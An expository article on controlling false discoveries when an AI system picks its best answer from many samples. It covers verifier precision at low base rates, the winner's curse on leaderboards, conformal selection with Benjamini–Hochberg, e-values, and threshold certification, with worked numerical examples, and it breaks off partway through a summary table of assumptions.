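# Controlling false discoveries when an AI system picks its best answer from many

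## Why the best of many answers is often worse than it looks

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The system draws N answers to one prompt, a verifier scores each of them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer, the winner. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts answers without access to the correct one, such as a reward model (a network trained to rate answers), a second language model acting as judge, a set of unit tests, or the model's own confidence. The best-known rival method, self-consistency, needs no verifier because it returns the most frequent final answer among the N samples.

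Picking the solution with the highest verifier score and picking the majority answer both improve on drawing a single solution. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. A single solution was right 51.9% of the time, the solution with the highest verifier score 60.8%, and the majority answer 66.6%.

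When an AI system picks its highest-scoring answer from many, it is hard to tell how likely that answer is to be right. A score reflects an answer's quality plus some error, so picking the highest score favours answers whose errors raised their scores. An error rate measured on ordinary answers therefore does not apply to the chosen one. Statisticians met the same problem long ago in clinical trials and genetics, and they have tools for it. The question here is whether those tools can provide a certificate, meaning a proven bound on error, for the answers that an AI system keeps.

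### Three selection problems

"Selection" covers three decisions that call for different guarantees.

When a system picks the best of N answers to a prompt, it compares them only with each other, so the verifier only has to rank those N answers correctly.

Releasing from a batch means choosing which of m new, ungraded answers, usually to different prompts, to release. For example, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures labelled open in a database of Erdős problems, and human experts then evaluated the results. Nobody expects such a project to settle every conjecture. The important measures are the share of released answers that are right and the share of the batch that is released (the coverage).

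A recipe is a whole pipeline, consisting of the prompt, the sampling settings, N, the verifier and the stopping rule. A developer tries several recipes on graded test questions and deploys the one with the best accuracy. Public leaderboards compare entire models in much the same way. In both cases, selection is based on average accuracy over many questions, and the winner's average may overstate its true accuracy.

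A deployed system often involves three choices: somebody chooses the recipe, the recipe picks a winner for each prompt, and a threshold determines which winners go out. A verifier can be decent at one of these jobs and poor at another. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would find acceptable. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the highest-scoring answer captured only 21% of the improvement a perfect pick would have brought over a random one.

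This is because most of the variation lay between prompts, 81% of it in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. The judge's scores could identify which prompts had generally drawn good answers, which helps when releasing answers from a batch but not when picking the best answer to one prompt. Coarse scoring made picking even harder, since the judge used only about 20 distinct values and two thirds of the pairs tied. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2% on a matched set of pairs, though that set included some very easy ones.

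### When nearly all candidates are wrong

Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate solutions to hard problems, and 10 of them are right. A verifier that accepts 90% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones would accept 9 right candidates and about 50 wrong ones. About 85% of the candidates it accepts would be wrong, even though it classifies 95% of all candidates correctly. This happens because wrong candidates outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the wrong ones is far more than 90% of the right ones.

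In general, let $p$ be the share of candidates that are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes $\tau$ for the rate at which a verifier accepts right candidates and $f$ for the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The wrong share among accepted candidates is then

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p\tau+(1-p)f}.$$

If half of the candidates were right, the same verifier would pass 450 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of the answers it passed would be wrong. We therefore can't judge much about the quality of the answers a verifier passes from its error rates alone. We also need to know $p$, which is lowest on the hard problems for which people draw many samples.

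The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. Ten thousand candidates would give 90 right and 495 wrong acceptances, so 85% of acceptances would still be wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows mathematically that, for best-of-N with independent samples and an accept-or-reject verifier, false acceptances limit precision no matter how large N is, while false rejections only slow the search and can be offset by a larger N.

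Assuming that only 5% of wrong answers get through is also optimistic. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the share of wrong answers that three kinds of verifier caught: 82–91% for public code tests, 35–56% for constraint checks on logic puzzles, and 9–13% for a language model checking its own olympiad solutions. Even at the best of these rates, 9% of wrong answers get through, which in the example above would mean accepting 89 wrong answers alongside the 9 right ones.

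*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the share of accepted answers that are wrong changes with difficulty. It grouped mathematics prompts by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted one answer and rejected another, having rejected every answer at smaller budgets. Human experts then regraded a sample of the accepted answers. They judged 28% wrong for prompts that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models given the same regrading task judged only 24% and 13% wrong in the five-to-eight group. A team that audits its verifier with another model may therefore greatly underestimate how many accepted answers are wrong.

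Verifiers that give a score instead of a verdict bring in a further effect. Best-of-N then returns a right answer only if the top-scoring right candidate beats the top-scoring wrong one, and Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse it as a race between those two maxima. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. When N is small the means decide the race, and when N is large the spreads do. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. Write $d$ for the gap between the two means and $s$ for the gap between the two standard deviations. The wrong side then catches up at roughly

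$$N^\star=e^{d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

With $d=1$ and $s=0.5$, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates. This leading-order approximation is rough at such small N, but the conditions behind it are common. Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had a higher mean score, and wrong answers often had a larger variance.

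### The winner's curse

Scores also mislead when all candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, N options have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error. The expected size of that error is 0.56 for N = 2 and 1.54 for N = 10, according to a table from their paper that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. For N = 100 it is 2.51, which is half the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 100 normal draws given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The expected error therefore grows more between 1 candidate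 and 10 than between 10 and 100.

The overstatement needs neither normal errors nor equal candidates. Call the winner $w$ and the truly best candidate $b$, and write $S$ for scores and $v$ for true values. Then

$$S_w-v_w\;\ge\;S_w-v_b\;\ge\;S_b-v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because $b$ has the highest true value, and the right one holds because $w$ has the highest score. If each score is unbiased, the last term is zero on average, so the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true value.

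The gap shrinks as the candidates' true values move apart, because luck then decides the winner less often. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, because an error common to all candidates shifts every score equally and cannot affect which one wins. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and a decision maker will pick that option. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only 50% of the time and the bias disappears.

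Choosing the highest scorer can still be the right decision even when its score overstates its true value. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities: the winner's score minus its own true value, the winner's score minus the true value of the best candidate, and the regret, which is the true value lost by not choosing the best candidate. Regret equals the first quantity minus the second. If all candidates are equally good, regret is zero, and the only error is treating the winner's score as its true value. A certificate for the winner has to account for the first quantity, the gap between its score and its own true value.

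Suppose ten recipes are all 70% accurate and each is tested on its own 500 questions. The standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points, so the highest score will average 73%, a bias of 3 points. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows that for equally good models with normal errors, this bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

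Top scores on real leaderboards are inflated by less than in the worst case. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks and 173 entries, is 0.9 points too high. The excess would have been more than 4.5 points if the entries were equally good and had independent errors, but they differ in quality and face the same tasks. The 0.9 points still matter because the median gain each time the top score rose during 2025 was 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

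Reusing a small test set many times inflates scores far more. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Corrections for the winner's curse differ in what they assume about the errors.

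### Error rates for what gets released

Statistical testing starts from a null hypothesis, a claim we keep unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is "this answer is wrong", and rejecting it means releasing the answer. A p-value is a number computed from the data that is rarely small when the null hypothesis is true. Specifically, for any threshold $t$, the probability that the p-value is $t$ or less is at most $t$ when the null hypothesis is true. Releasing every answer with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore lets through, on average, at most 5% of the wrong answers, like the verifier in the example. That example also shows why testing each answer separately is not enough.

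Let R be the number of answers released and V the number of those that are wrong. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. Keeping it below 5% for 1,000 candidates by the simplest route means testing each at a level of 1 in 20,000, and few right answers would survive that. The false discovery rate (FDR) is more lenient. It is the expected share of wrong answers among those released,

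$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

and it can never exceed the family-wise error rate. Because it is an average over batches, an FDR of 10% allows individual batches with 30% wrong answers, provided that others have fewer.

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when nothing is released. The FDR therefore differs from the selective error, which is the probability that an answer is wrong given that it was released. If we draw one candidate at random from the 1,000 and treat it as its own batch, the chance that it is both wrong and accepted is 0.99 × 0.05, just under 5%, so the FDR is below 5%. But the answers the verifier accepts are wrong 85% of the time. The FDR is low almost entirely because batches that release nothing count as zero. The two rates are close for large batches that almost always release many answers, but someone judging a single released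 answer needs the selective error.

### Graded examples and evidence that accumulates

Turning a verifier's scores into p-values requires a calibration set of n prompts with graded answers. Applying this calibration to new answers assumes that the graded and new items are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but items can be exchangeable without being independent.

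Suppose the calibration set contains 99 wrong answers, and a new wrong answer is exchangeable with them. If there are no ties, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one ranks first with probability 1 in 100. Its rank from the top, divided by 100, is a valid p-value however bad the verifier is. Conformal selection, a method for releasing part of a batch, uses these p-values.

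Best-of-N selection can invalidate this argument. If the system draws ten wrong answers, all exchangeable with the 99, and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer beats the whole calibration set with probability 10/109, or about 9%, although its rank still suggests 1%. Running the same best-of-ten procedure on the calibration prompts and grading those winners corrects this. Exchangeability can also fail when the graded examples come from a different source. *From Solvers to Research* warns that the public records of AI work on Erdős problems are not exchangeable trials, since some rest on expert review, some on authors' own disclosures and some on machine-checked proofs.

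P-values usually require the amount of data to be fixed in advance. Someone who keeps testing an answer until the result looks convincing needs a different measure, such as an e-value. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that the gambler's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ or more is at most $\alpha$, the error level to be guaranteed.

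An e-process extends this over time, usually by multiplying the wealth by a new factor for each new piece of evidence. Under the null hypothesis, each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything seen before. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, so the bound holds even if one checks after every observation and stops at any time.

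Hu and Tang tried several acceptance rules, including a test of this kind that compares a rewritten instruction with the current one. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the rewrite at each item where exactly one of the two instructions succeeds. It accepts the rewrite once the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. At even odds, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so for $\alpha$ = 0.05 the fastest way to reach the required 20 is to win eight times in a row. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee covers one fixed candidate tested on fresh items. Their loops chose the best of several rewrites before testing and reused the same items in every generation, and either practice voids the guarantee.

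## Theorems for releasing part of a batch

Suppose a system has produced one answer to each of m new prompts, and its owner wants to release as many as possible without grading any of them. If the owner works out a confidence level for each answer and releases the confident ones, the error rate among the released answers can be far higher than the confidence level suggests. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with a library of molecules of which only 3% were active against HIV. It uses conformal prediction, a standard method that gives each item a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label for a chosen share of all items. With a guarantee of 90%, about 80% of the molecules labelled only "active" were inactive. With a guarantee of 99%, more than 35% still were. The guarantee held in both cases, but it covers the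 average molecule, and the method met it mostly by giving molecules both labels. The few molecules with a single label were a selected group with a far higher error rate.

Two families of theorems give guarantees for the selected group itself. Conformal selection sets a new threshold for each batch and bounds the false discovery rate (FDR). A threshold certificate tests fixed thresholds on graded answers and, with high probability, bounds the selective error of everything released afterwards.

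### Conformal selection

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, adapted Jin and Candès's method to question answering and to writing radiology reports. They start with prompts that have reference answers and grade the model's answer to each one. They then split the graded prompts at random into two parts. On one part they train a predictor of correctness, which serves as the verifier and can be as simple as a logistic regression. For question answering, its inputs include the model's own estimate of whether its answer is true and several measures of how much 20 sampled answers to the same question agree. The other part is the calibration set of n prompts.

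Let $s_i$ be the verifier's score for answer $i$. The conformal p-value of a new answer $j$ is

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{\text{wrong calibration answers } i \text{ with } s_i\ge s_j\}}{n+1}.$$

An answer gets a small p-value if few wrong calibration answers score as high as it does. Right calibration answers never add to the numerator, but they do count towards n in the denominator. This differs from ranking a new answer among wrong answers only, and it changes what the p-value means. Suppose 33 of 99 graded answers are wrong. A new answer that outscores all 33 gets a p-value of 0.01. If that new answer is wrong, it had a probability of 1 in 34, or about 3%, of doing so well, which makes 0.01 too small for an ordinary p-value. But only about a third of new answers are wrong, so the probability that an answer is wrong *and* outscores all 33 is about 1%. In general,

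$$P(p_j\le t \text{ and answer } j \text{ is wrong})\le t .$$

Jin and Candès show that this weaker property is enough to control the FDR. It also allows more releases, because the p-values shrink as the base error falls.

"Wrong" here means that the answer failed the grading rule, so any mistakes in the rule carry over to the guarantee. For question answering, Gui and colleagues accept an answer if its wording overlaps enough with the reference. When one question asked for the club where Sally Bowles works in the film *Cabaret*, the model answered "Kit Kat Klub", and the rule graded this as wrong because the reference answer was "KitKat". The verifier's score was above the release threshold, so this correct answer would be released and count as a false discovery. A lenient rule can make the opposite mistake. For chest X-rays, software extracts 14 findings from the model's report and from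 the radiologist's, and the model's report passes if at least 12 match, so a report that passes may still miss two findings.

The p-values then go into the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which dates from 1995. Sort them from smallest to largest, and write $p_{(k)}$ for the k-th. Find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{\alpha k}{m},$$

and release the $k$ answers with the smallest p-values. If no $k$ qualifies, release nothing.

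In an example with n = 99 graded answers, a batch of m = 20 and a target of $\alpha$ = 0.10, the thresholds are 0.005k. The six smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.10.

| k | k-th smallest p-value | Threshold 0.005k | At or below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | no |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.020 | yes |
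| 5 | 0.03 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.030 | no |

No later p-value qualifies either, since even the last threshold is only 0.10. The largest qualifying $k$ is 4, so the rule releases four answers, even though the comparisons failed at $k = 1$ and $k = 3$. Releasing every answer with a p-value of 0.10 or less would have released six answers, with no bound on the share that are wrong. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the target equally among the 20 tests, would have required a p-value of 0.005 or less. With 99 graded answers the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so this correction could not have released any answers.

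Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe the same procedure without p-values. Line up the calibration and new answers by score and remove them one at a time from the bottom. After each removal, estimate the share of wrong answers among the new ones that remain:

$$\frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+\text{wrong calibration answers remaining}}{\text{new answers remaining}}.$$

The procedure stops as soon as the estimate is $\alpha$ or less and releases the remaining new answers. In the example, one wrong calibration answer scores above the fourth new answer, so the estimate for four releases is (20/100) × (2/4) = 0.10. The estimate would be 0.12 for five releases and 0.13 for six. The factor m/(n+1) adjusts for the different sizes of the batch and the calibration set, and the extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the possibility that the next answer is wrong.

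### Why the guarantee holds

*Conformal Alignment* proves that this procedure keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ for any n and m, however bad the verifier is. With a useless verifier, the procedure releases fewer answers.

The proof ranks answers, smallest first, by a value that is $-s_i$ if answer $i$ is wrong and $M-s_i$ if it is right, where $M$ is so large that every right answer ranks behind every wrong one. If answer $j$ is exchangeable with the $n$ calibration answers, its rank among all $n+1$ values is equally likely to be anything from 1 to $n+1$. Let $p_j^*$ be this rank divided by $n+1$. Computing $p_j^*$ requires knowing whether answer $j$ is right. But if the answer is wrong, $p_j^*$ equals the computable $p_j$, because only wrong calibration answers with scores at least as high rank ahead of it. So the probability that $j$ is wrong and $p_j\le t$ is at most the probability that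 $p_j^*\le t$, which is at most $t$.

The FDR is the sum of one term for each new answer. The term for answer $j$ is the expected value of a quantity that equals $1/R$ if $j$ is wrong and released, and zero otherwise, where $R$ is the number of releases. If $R$ were always some fixed $k$, the rule would release $j$ only when $p_j\le\alpha k/m$. The probability that $j$ is wrong and released would then be at most $\alpha k/m$, so its term would be at most $\alpha/m$. The $m$ terms would add up to at most $\alpha$.

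In reality, R varies and depends on the same p-values. All m p-values also share one calibration set, so if its wrong answers have unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch is too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied this dependence in a related problem, where a reference set of ordinary items helps to detect unusual new ones. They proved that the p-values have positive regression dependence on a subset, which means that when the p-value of an ordinary item is larger, the others tend to be larger too. In our setting, the wrong answers are the ordinary items and the right answers are the unusual ones.

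Benjamini–Hochberg tolerates this kind of dependence because the errors come diluted. When a wrong answer gets a small p-value by luck, the other p-values tend to be small as well. More answers then go out, and the one error makes up a smaller share of them. In symbols, write $t_k=\alpha k/m$, and let R be the number of releases. The term for answer $j$ is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{P(p_j^*\le t_k,\;R=k)}{k}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}P(R=k\mid p_j^*\le t_k)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

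The left inequality uses $P(p_j^*\le t_k)\le\alpha k/m$. For the right inequality, each probability equals $P(R\le k\mid p_j^*\le t_k)-P(R\le k-1\mid p_j^*\le t_k)$. Under positive dependence, loosening the condition on $p_j^*$ from $t_{k-1}$ to $t_k$ can only make a small $R$ more likely. Replacing the subtracted probability with $P(R\le k-1\mid p_j^*\le t_{k-1})$ therefore cannot decrease the difference. The terms then cancel in pairs, and what remains is at most 1.

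This argument requires independent data. Jin and Candès give another proof that requires only exchangeable data. It holds the other new answers fixed and does not require positive dependence. *Conformal Alignment* relies on this version.

The dependence created by the shared calibration set is weak. Bates and colleagues calculate that the p-values of two ordinary items have a correlation of 1/(n+2), which is about 0.01 for n = 99. But even this weak dependence can invalidate other procedures. For example, Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of all p-values in a batch to test whether the batch contains any unusual items. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because thousands of tiny correlations add up. A team that uses conformal p-values in another test therefore has to check that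 the test remains valid when the p-values share a calibration set.

In *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that conformal p-values are too conservative. The new answer's true quality is unknown, so the procedure uses the cutoff between bad and good quality in its place, which can make $p_j$ larger than $p_j^*$. The objection is strongest when quality is a number and the ranking uses it directly. With the large constant $M$, the two p-values of a wrong answer are equal and little is lost. Qin and colleagues propose estimating the odds that each item is bad and putting a threshold on those odds. They find that this method performs about as well as conformal selection with the constant $M$ in models where the noise is the same for every item. Their method's FDR guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the statistical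 model is correctly specified.

### Certifying a threshold

The other approach fixes a rule such as "release if the score is at least 0.8" and asks how often its releases are wrong. If the calibration answers are independent draws from the same source as future answers, the number of wrong ones among those the rule releases follows a binomial distribution. Say the rule releases $r$ calibration answers, of which $e$ are wrong. The null hypothesis is that the rule's selective error exceeds $\alpha$, and its p-value is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors in $r$ answers when each is wrong with probability $\alpha$:

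$$p=\sum_{i=0}^{e}\binom{r}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{r-i}.$$

Equivalently, the rule passes if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is at most $\alpha$. This limit is the largest error rate that the data do not rule out at the chosen significance level.

People usually consider more than one rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which calculates an upper confidence bound on the error at each threshold and then selects the threshold that releases the most answers among those whose bounds meet the target. If ten thresholds each have a 10% chance of a misleadingly low bound, the chance that at least one of them has such a bound can be much higher than 10%, and this selection favours thresholds with misleadingly low bounds.

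*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search for a threshold as multiple testing. The null hypothesis for each threshold is that its error is above $\alpha$. A procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\delta$ returns a list of thresholds, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every threshold on the list has error at most $\alpha$. The user may then pick any of them, even by reusing the calibration data, and usually picks the one that releases the most answers.

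The simplest such procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of $G$ thresholds at level $\delta/G$. Fixed-sequence testing often does better. The user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, normally from strict to lenient, then tests each in turn at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. Dividing by $G$ is unnecessary because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

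Suppose there are 300 graded answers and ten thresholds, with $\alpha$ = 0.10 and $\delta$ = 0.10. The four strictest give these results:

| Threshold | Calibration answers released | Wrong | Observed error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 0.017 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17 |

Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.01 or less and certifies thresholds down to 0.8, which releases half of the answers. Fixed-sequence testing allows p-values up to 0.10 at each step and certifies thresholds down to 0.7, which releases two thirds. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the threshold of 0.7 is 10.5% at Bonferroni's level of 0.01 and 8.2% at the full level of 0.10.

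Fixed-sequence testing can stop too early if the order begins with a very strict threshold. If the first threshold had released only 15 calibration answers, all of them right, the p-value would have been $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.21. The procedure would have stopped there and certified nothing, even though the data support much looser thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version that starts at several points along the order and divides $\delta$ among them.

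The rules can be more complex than a threshold on a single score. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a fixed list of 23 rules built from checks such as solving the problem again. One kind of rule keeps drawing new solutions and releases the answer if a set number agree with it before a set number disagree. With $\delta$ = 0.05, each rule has to pass at a level of about 0.002. By default, the method then chooses the certified rule with the highest coverage, but it can instead choose the cheapest certified rule that releases at least 60% of the calibration answers.

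The error also does not have to fall steadily as the rules get stricter. *When to Forget* (2026) uses fixed-sequence testing with exact binomial tests to choose a policy for editing the context of a long-running AI agent. The policies are not naturally nested, and each must satisfy limits on two different risks. The procedure splits the failure probability of 0.05 equally between the two risks, so a policy passes only if both tests succeed at the 0.025 level.

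### An average against a probability

Conformal selection and threshold certificates give different guarantees, even when both use $\alpha$ = 0.10. Conformal selection keeps the *average* share of releases that are wrong at or below 10%, averaged over both calibration sets and batches. A threshold certificate bounds the selective error of one particular rule, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set.

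Fixed-sequence testing gives a stricter guarantee than conformal selection, so it can release fewer answers. Suppose conformal selection uses the 300 graded answers from the table above and a batch of 300 new answers, 250 of which score at least 0.6. It estimates the share wrong at that cutoff as (300/301) × (21/250), or 8.4%, which is below the 10% limit, so it releases at least those 250. Fixed-sequence testing stops at 0.7 because 20 errors among the 250 graded answers that score at least 0.6 are not strong enough evidence that the true error rate is below 10%. Gui and colleagues consider it an advantage that conformal selection needs no correction for the number of thresholds searched.

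The theorem's guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a team usually has one set and uses it many times. Bates and colleagues examine how much this matters for p-values that rank new items among ordinary ones only. For a fixed cutoff, the true rate at which ordinary items get through follows a beta distribution over calibration sets. With 99 ordinary items and a cutoff of 0.10, the rate averages 10% but exceeds 15% for about 6% of calibration sets. A team with such a set would exceed its target batch after batch, and this would not contradict the theorem.

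Bates and colleagues therefore also offer adjusted p-values, which are valid for the calibration set at hand with probability $1-\delta$. With 1,000 calibration items and $\delta$ = 0.1, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Given the calibration set, the adjusted p-values of independent new items are independent of each other, so they also work in tests such as Fisher's.

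FDR and selective error differ most when every answer in every batch is wrong. A system can still keep the FDR at 10% by releasing nothing in 90% of cases. Its selective error, however, is 100% even if it rarely releases anything, so, as Gui and colleagues note, no procedure that sometimes releases answers can control it. A threshold certificate handles this case by allowing a small chance of failure. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it certifies no rule. If it certifies one by mistake, every later release under that rule is wrong until somebody grades more answers.

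Neither guarantee covers the particular answers released today, but the certificate is more practical for systems that answer one user at a time. Its threshold stays the same for all future answers, whereas conformal selection requires a whole batch to determine which answers in it to release.

### Graded quality

Many outputs are neither right nor wrong. A radiology report may contain one slip or five, and a false lead in drug discovery may waste a little money or a lot. Let $L_j$ be the loss from releasing answer $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, bound the expected average loss per released answer,

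$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{j\text{ released}}L_j}{\max(R,1)}\right]\le\alpha.$$

If every loss is 0 or 1, this is the FDR.

P-values suit yes-or-no hypotheses, so Bai and Jin use e-values. An e-value usually has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. They replace that condition with $\mathbb{E}[L_jE_j]\le1$, where $L_j$ is the loss and $E_j\ge0$ is the e-value. A large $E_j$ is evidence that the loss is small. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the condition means that $E_j$ averages at most 1 over all answers when right answers are counted as 0.

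To choose what to release, they apply the e-BH rule of Wang and Ramdas (2022), a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. Find the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ answers have

$$E_j\ge\frac{m}{\alpha k},$$

and release those answers. The proof takes two steps. A released answer satisfies $1\le\alpha kE_j/m$, so its loss is at most $\alpha kL_jE_j/m$. Dividing by the number released, $k$, cancels the only quantity that depended on the rest of the batch and leaves $\alpha L_jE_j/m$, which has an expected value of at most $\alpha/m$. Adding up m such terms gives $\alpha$. Nothing in this argument restricts how the e-values depend on each other, so the positive dependence that Benjamini–Hochberg needed has no role here.

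The e-values themselves come from exchangeability. Take the n calibration answers and the new one, and suppose for a moment that all losses are known. Set a cutoff $T$ that does not depend on the order of the answers, and add up the losses of those scoring at least $T$. Each answer contributes some share of this total. The n + 1 shares add up to 1 (or to 0 if the total is zero), and by exchangeability they all have the same expected value, so the new answer's share averages at most 1/(n+1). It follows that

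$$E_j=\frac{(n+1)\,\mathbf 1\{s_j\ge T\}}{L_j+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\ge T\}}$$

satisfies the condition, where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The new answer's loss is unknown, so Bai and Jin calculate this expression for every possible loss from 0 to 1 and keep the smallest result. They choose $T$ as the loosest cutoff at which an estimate of the average loss per release stays within the target.

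In the example with 99 graded answers and a batch of 20, one wrong calibration answer scored above the cutoff. If the new answer's loss is taken to be 1, each of the top four answers gets an e-value of 100/(1 + 1) = 50. The e-BH threshold for four releases is 20/(0.10 × 4), which is also 50, so e-BH releases the same four answers. Bai and Jin prove that their method reproduces conformal selection exactly whenever losses are 0 or 1 and the new answer's loss is set to 1. With graded losses, ten calibration answers with a loss of 0.1 each would have counted the same as the one entirely wrong answer.

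That equivalence is also a limitation, because an average loss of 0.1 might mean that every released report has a small flaw or that one in ten is worthless. Users who care about the difference need a loss function that penalises serious errors more heavily, or a separate bound on the share of serious errors. They also have to decide what to maximise. Bai and Jin show that when some answers are worth more than others, the best ranking with large samples uses the ratio (expected loss − $\alpha$) / (expected reward). Ranking by expected loss alone can leave valuable answers unreleased.

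E-BH can leave some of its error budget unused, because it treats an e-value just below the threshold the same as zero. Bai and Jin recover part of it by dividing the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1 before applying the rule. The bound still holds and the set of releases can only grow, but whether a borderline answer is released depends partly on the random number.

Graded losses also have a guarantee with a failure probability. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) searches a finite grid of threshold pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pair it returns keeps the average loss among released outputs at or below $\alpha$ and releases at least a chosen share of outputs. The second condition matters because a rule that releases almost nothing can meet any error target without being useful.

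How much any method can release depends on the generator. Suppose the average loss over all answers is $\mu$, which is above the target, and the largest possible loss is $M$. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives that a rule whose releases have an average loss of at most $\alpha$ must withhold at least a share

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

of the answers. The bound assumes the ideal case in which everything withheld has the maximum loss. For a model with 72 billion parameters that had to find names in text, the average loss was 0.24, so a target of 0.10 meant withholding at least 15.6% of outputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.42, it was at least 35.6%. When losses are 0 or 1, this is the same limit that Lee and colleagues calculate for their mathematics answers: with a base error of 4.26% and a target of 1.5%, even a perfect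 verifier could release no more than 97.2%.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems make assumptions only about the data and what the user decides before looking at it. The verifier can have any accuracy, and its scores need not be meaningful probabilities.

| Theorem | Data | Decided without the calibration data | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal selection, independent data (Jin and Candès) | Graded and new items are independent draws from one distribution; a random draw settles ties | Verifier and standard for a right answer | FDR |
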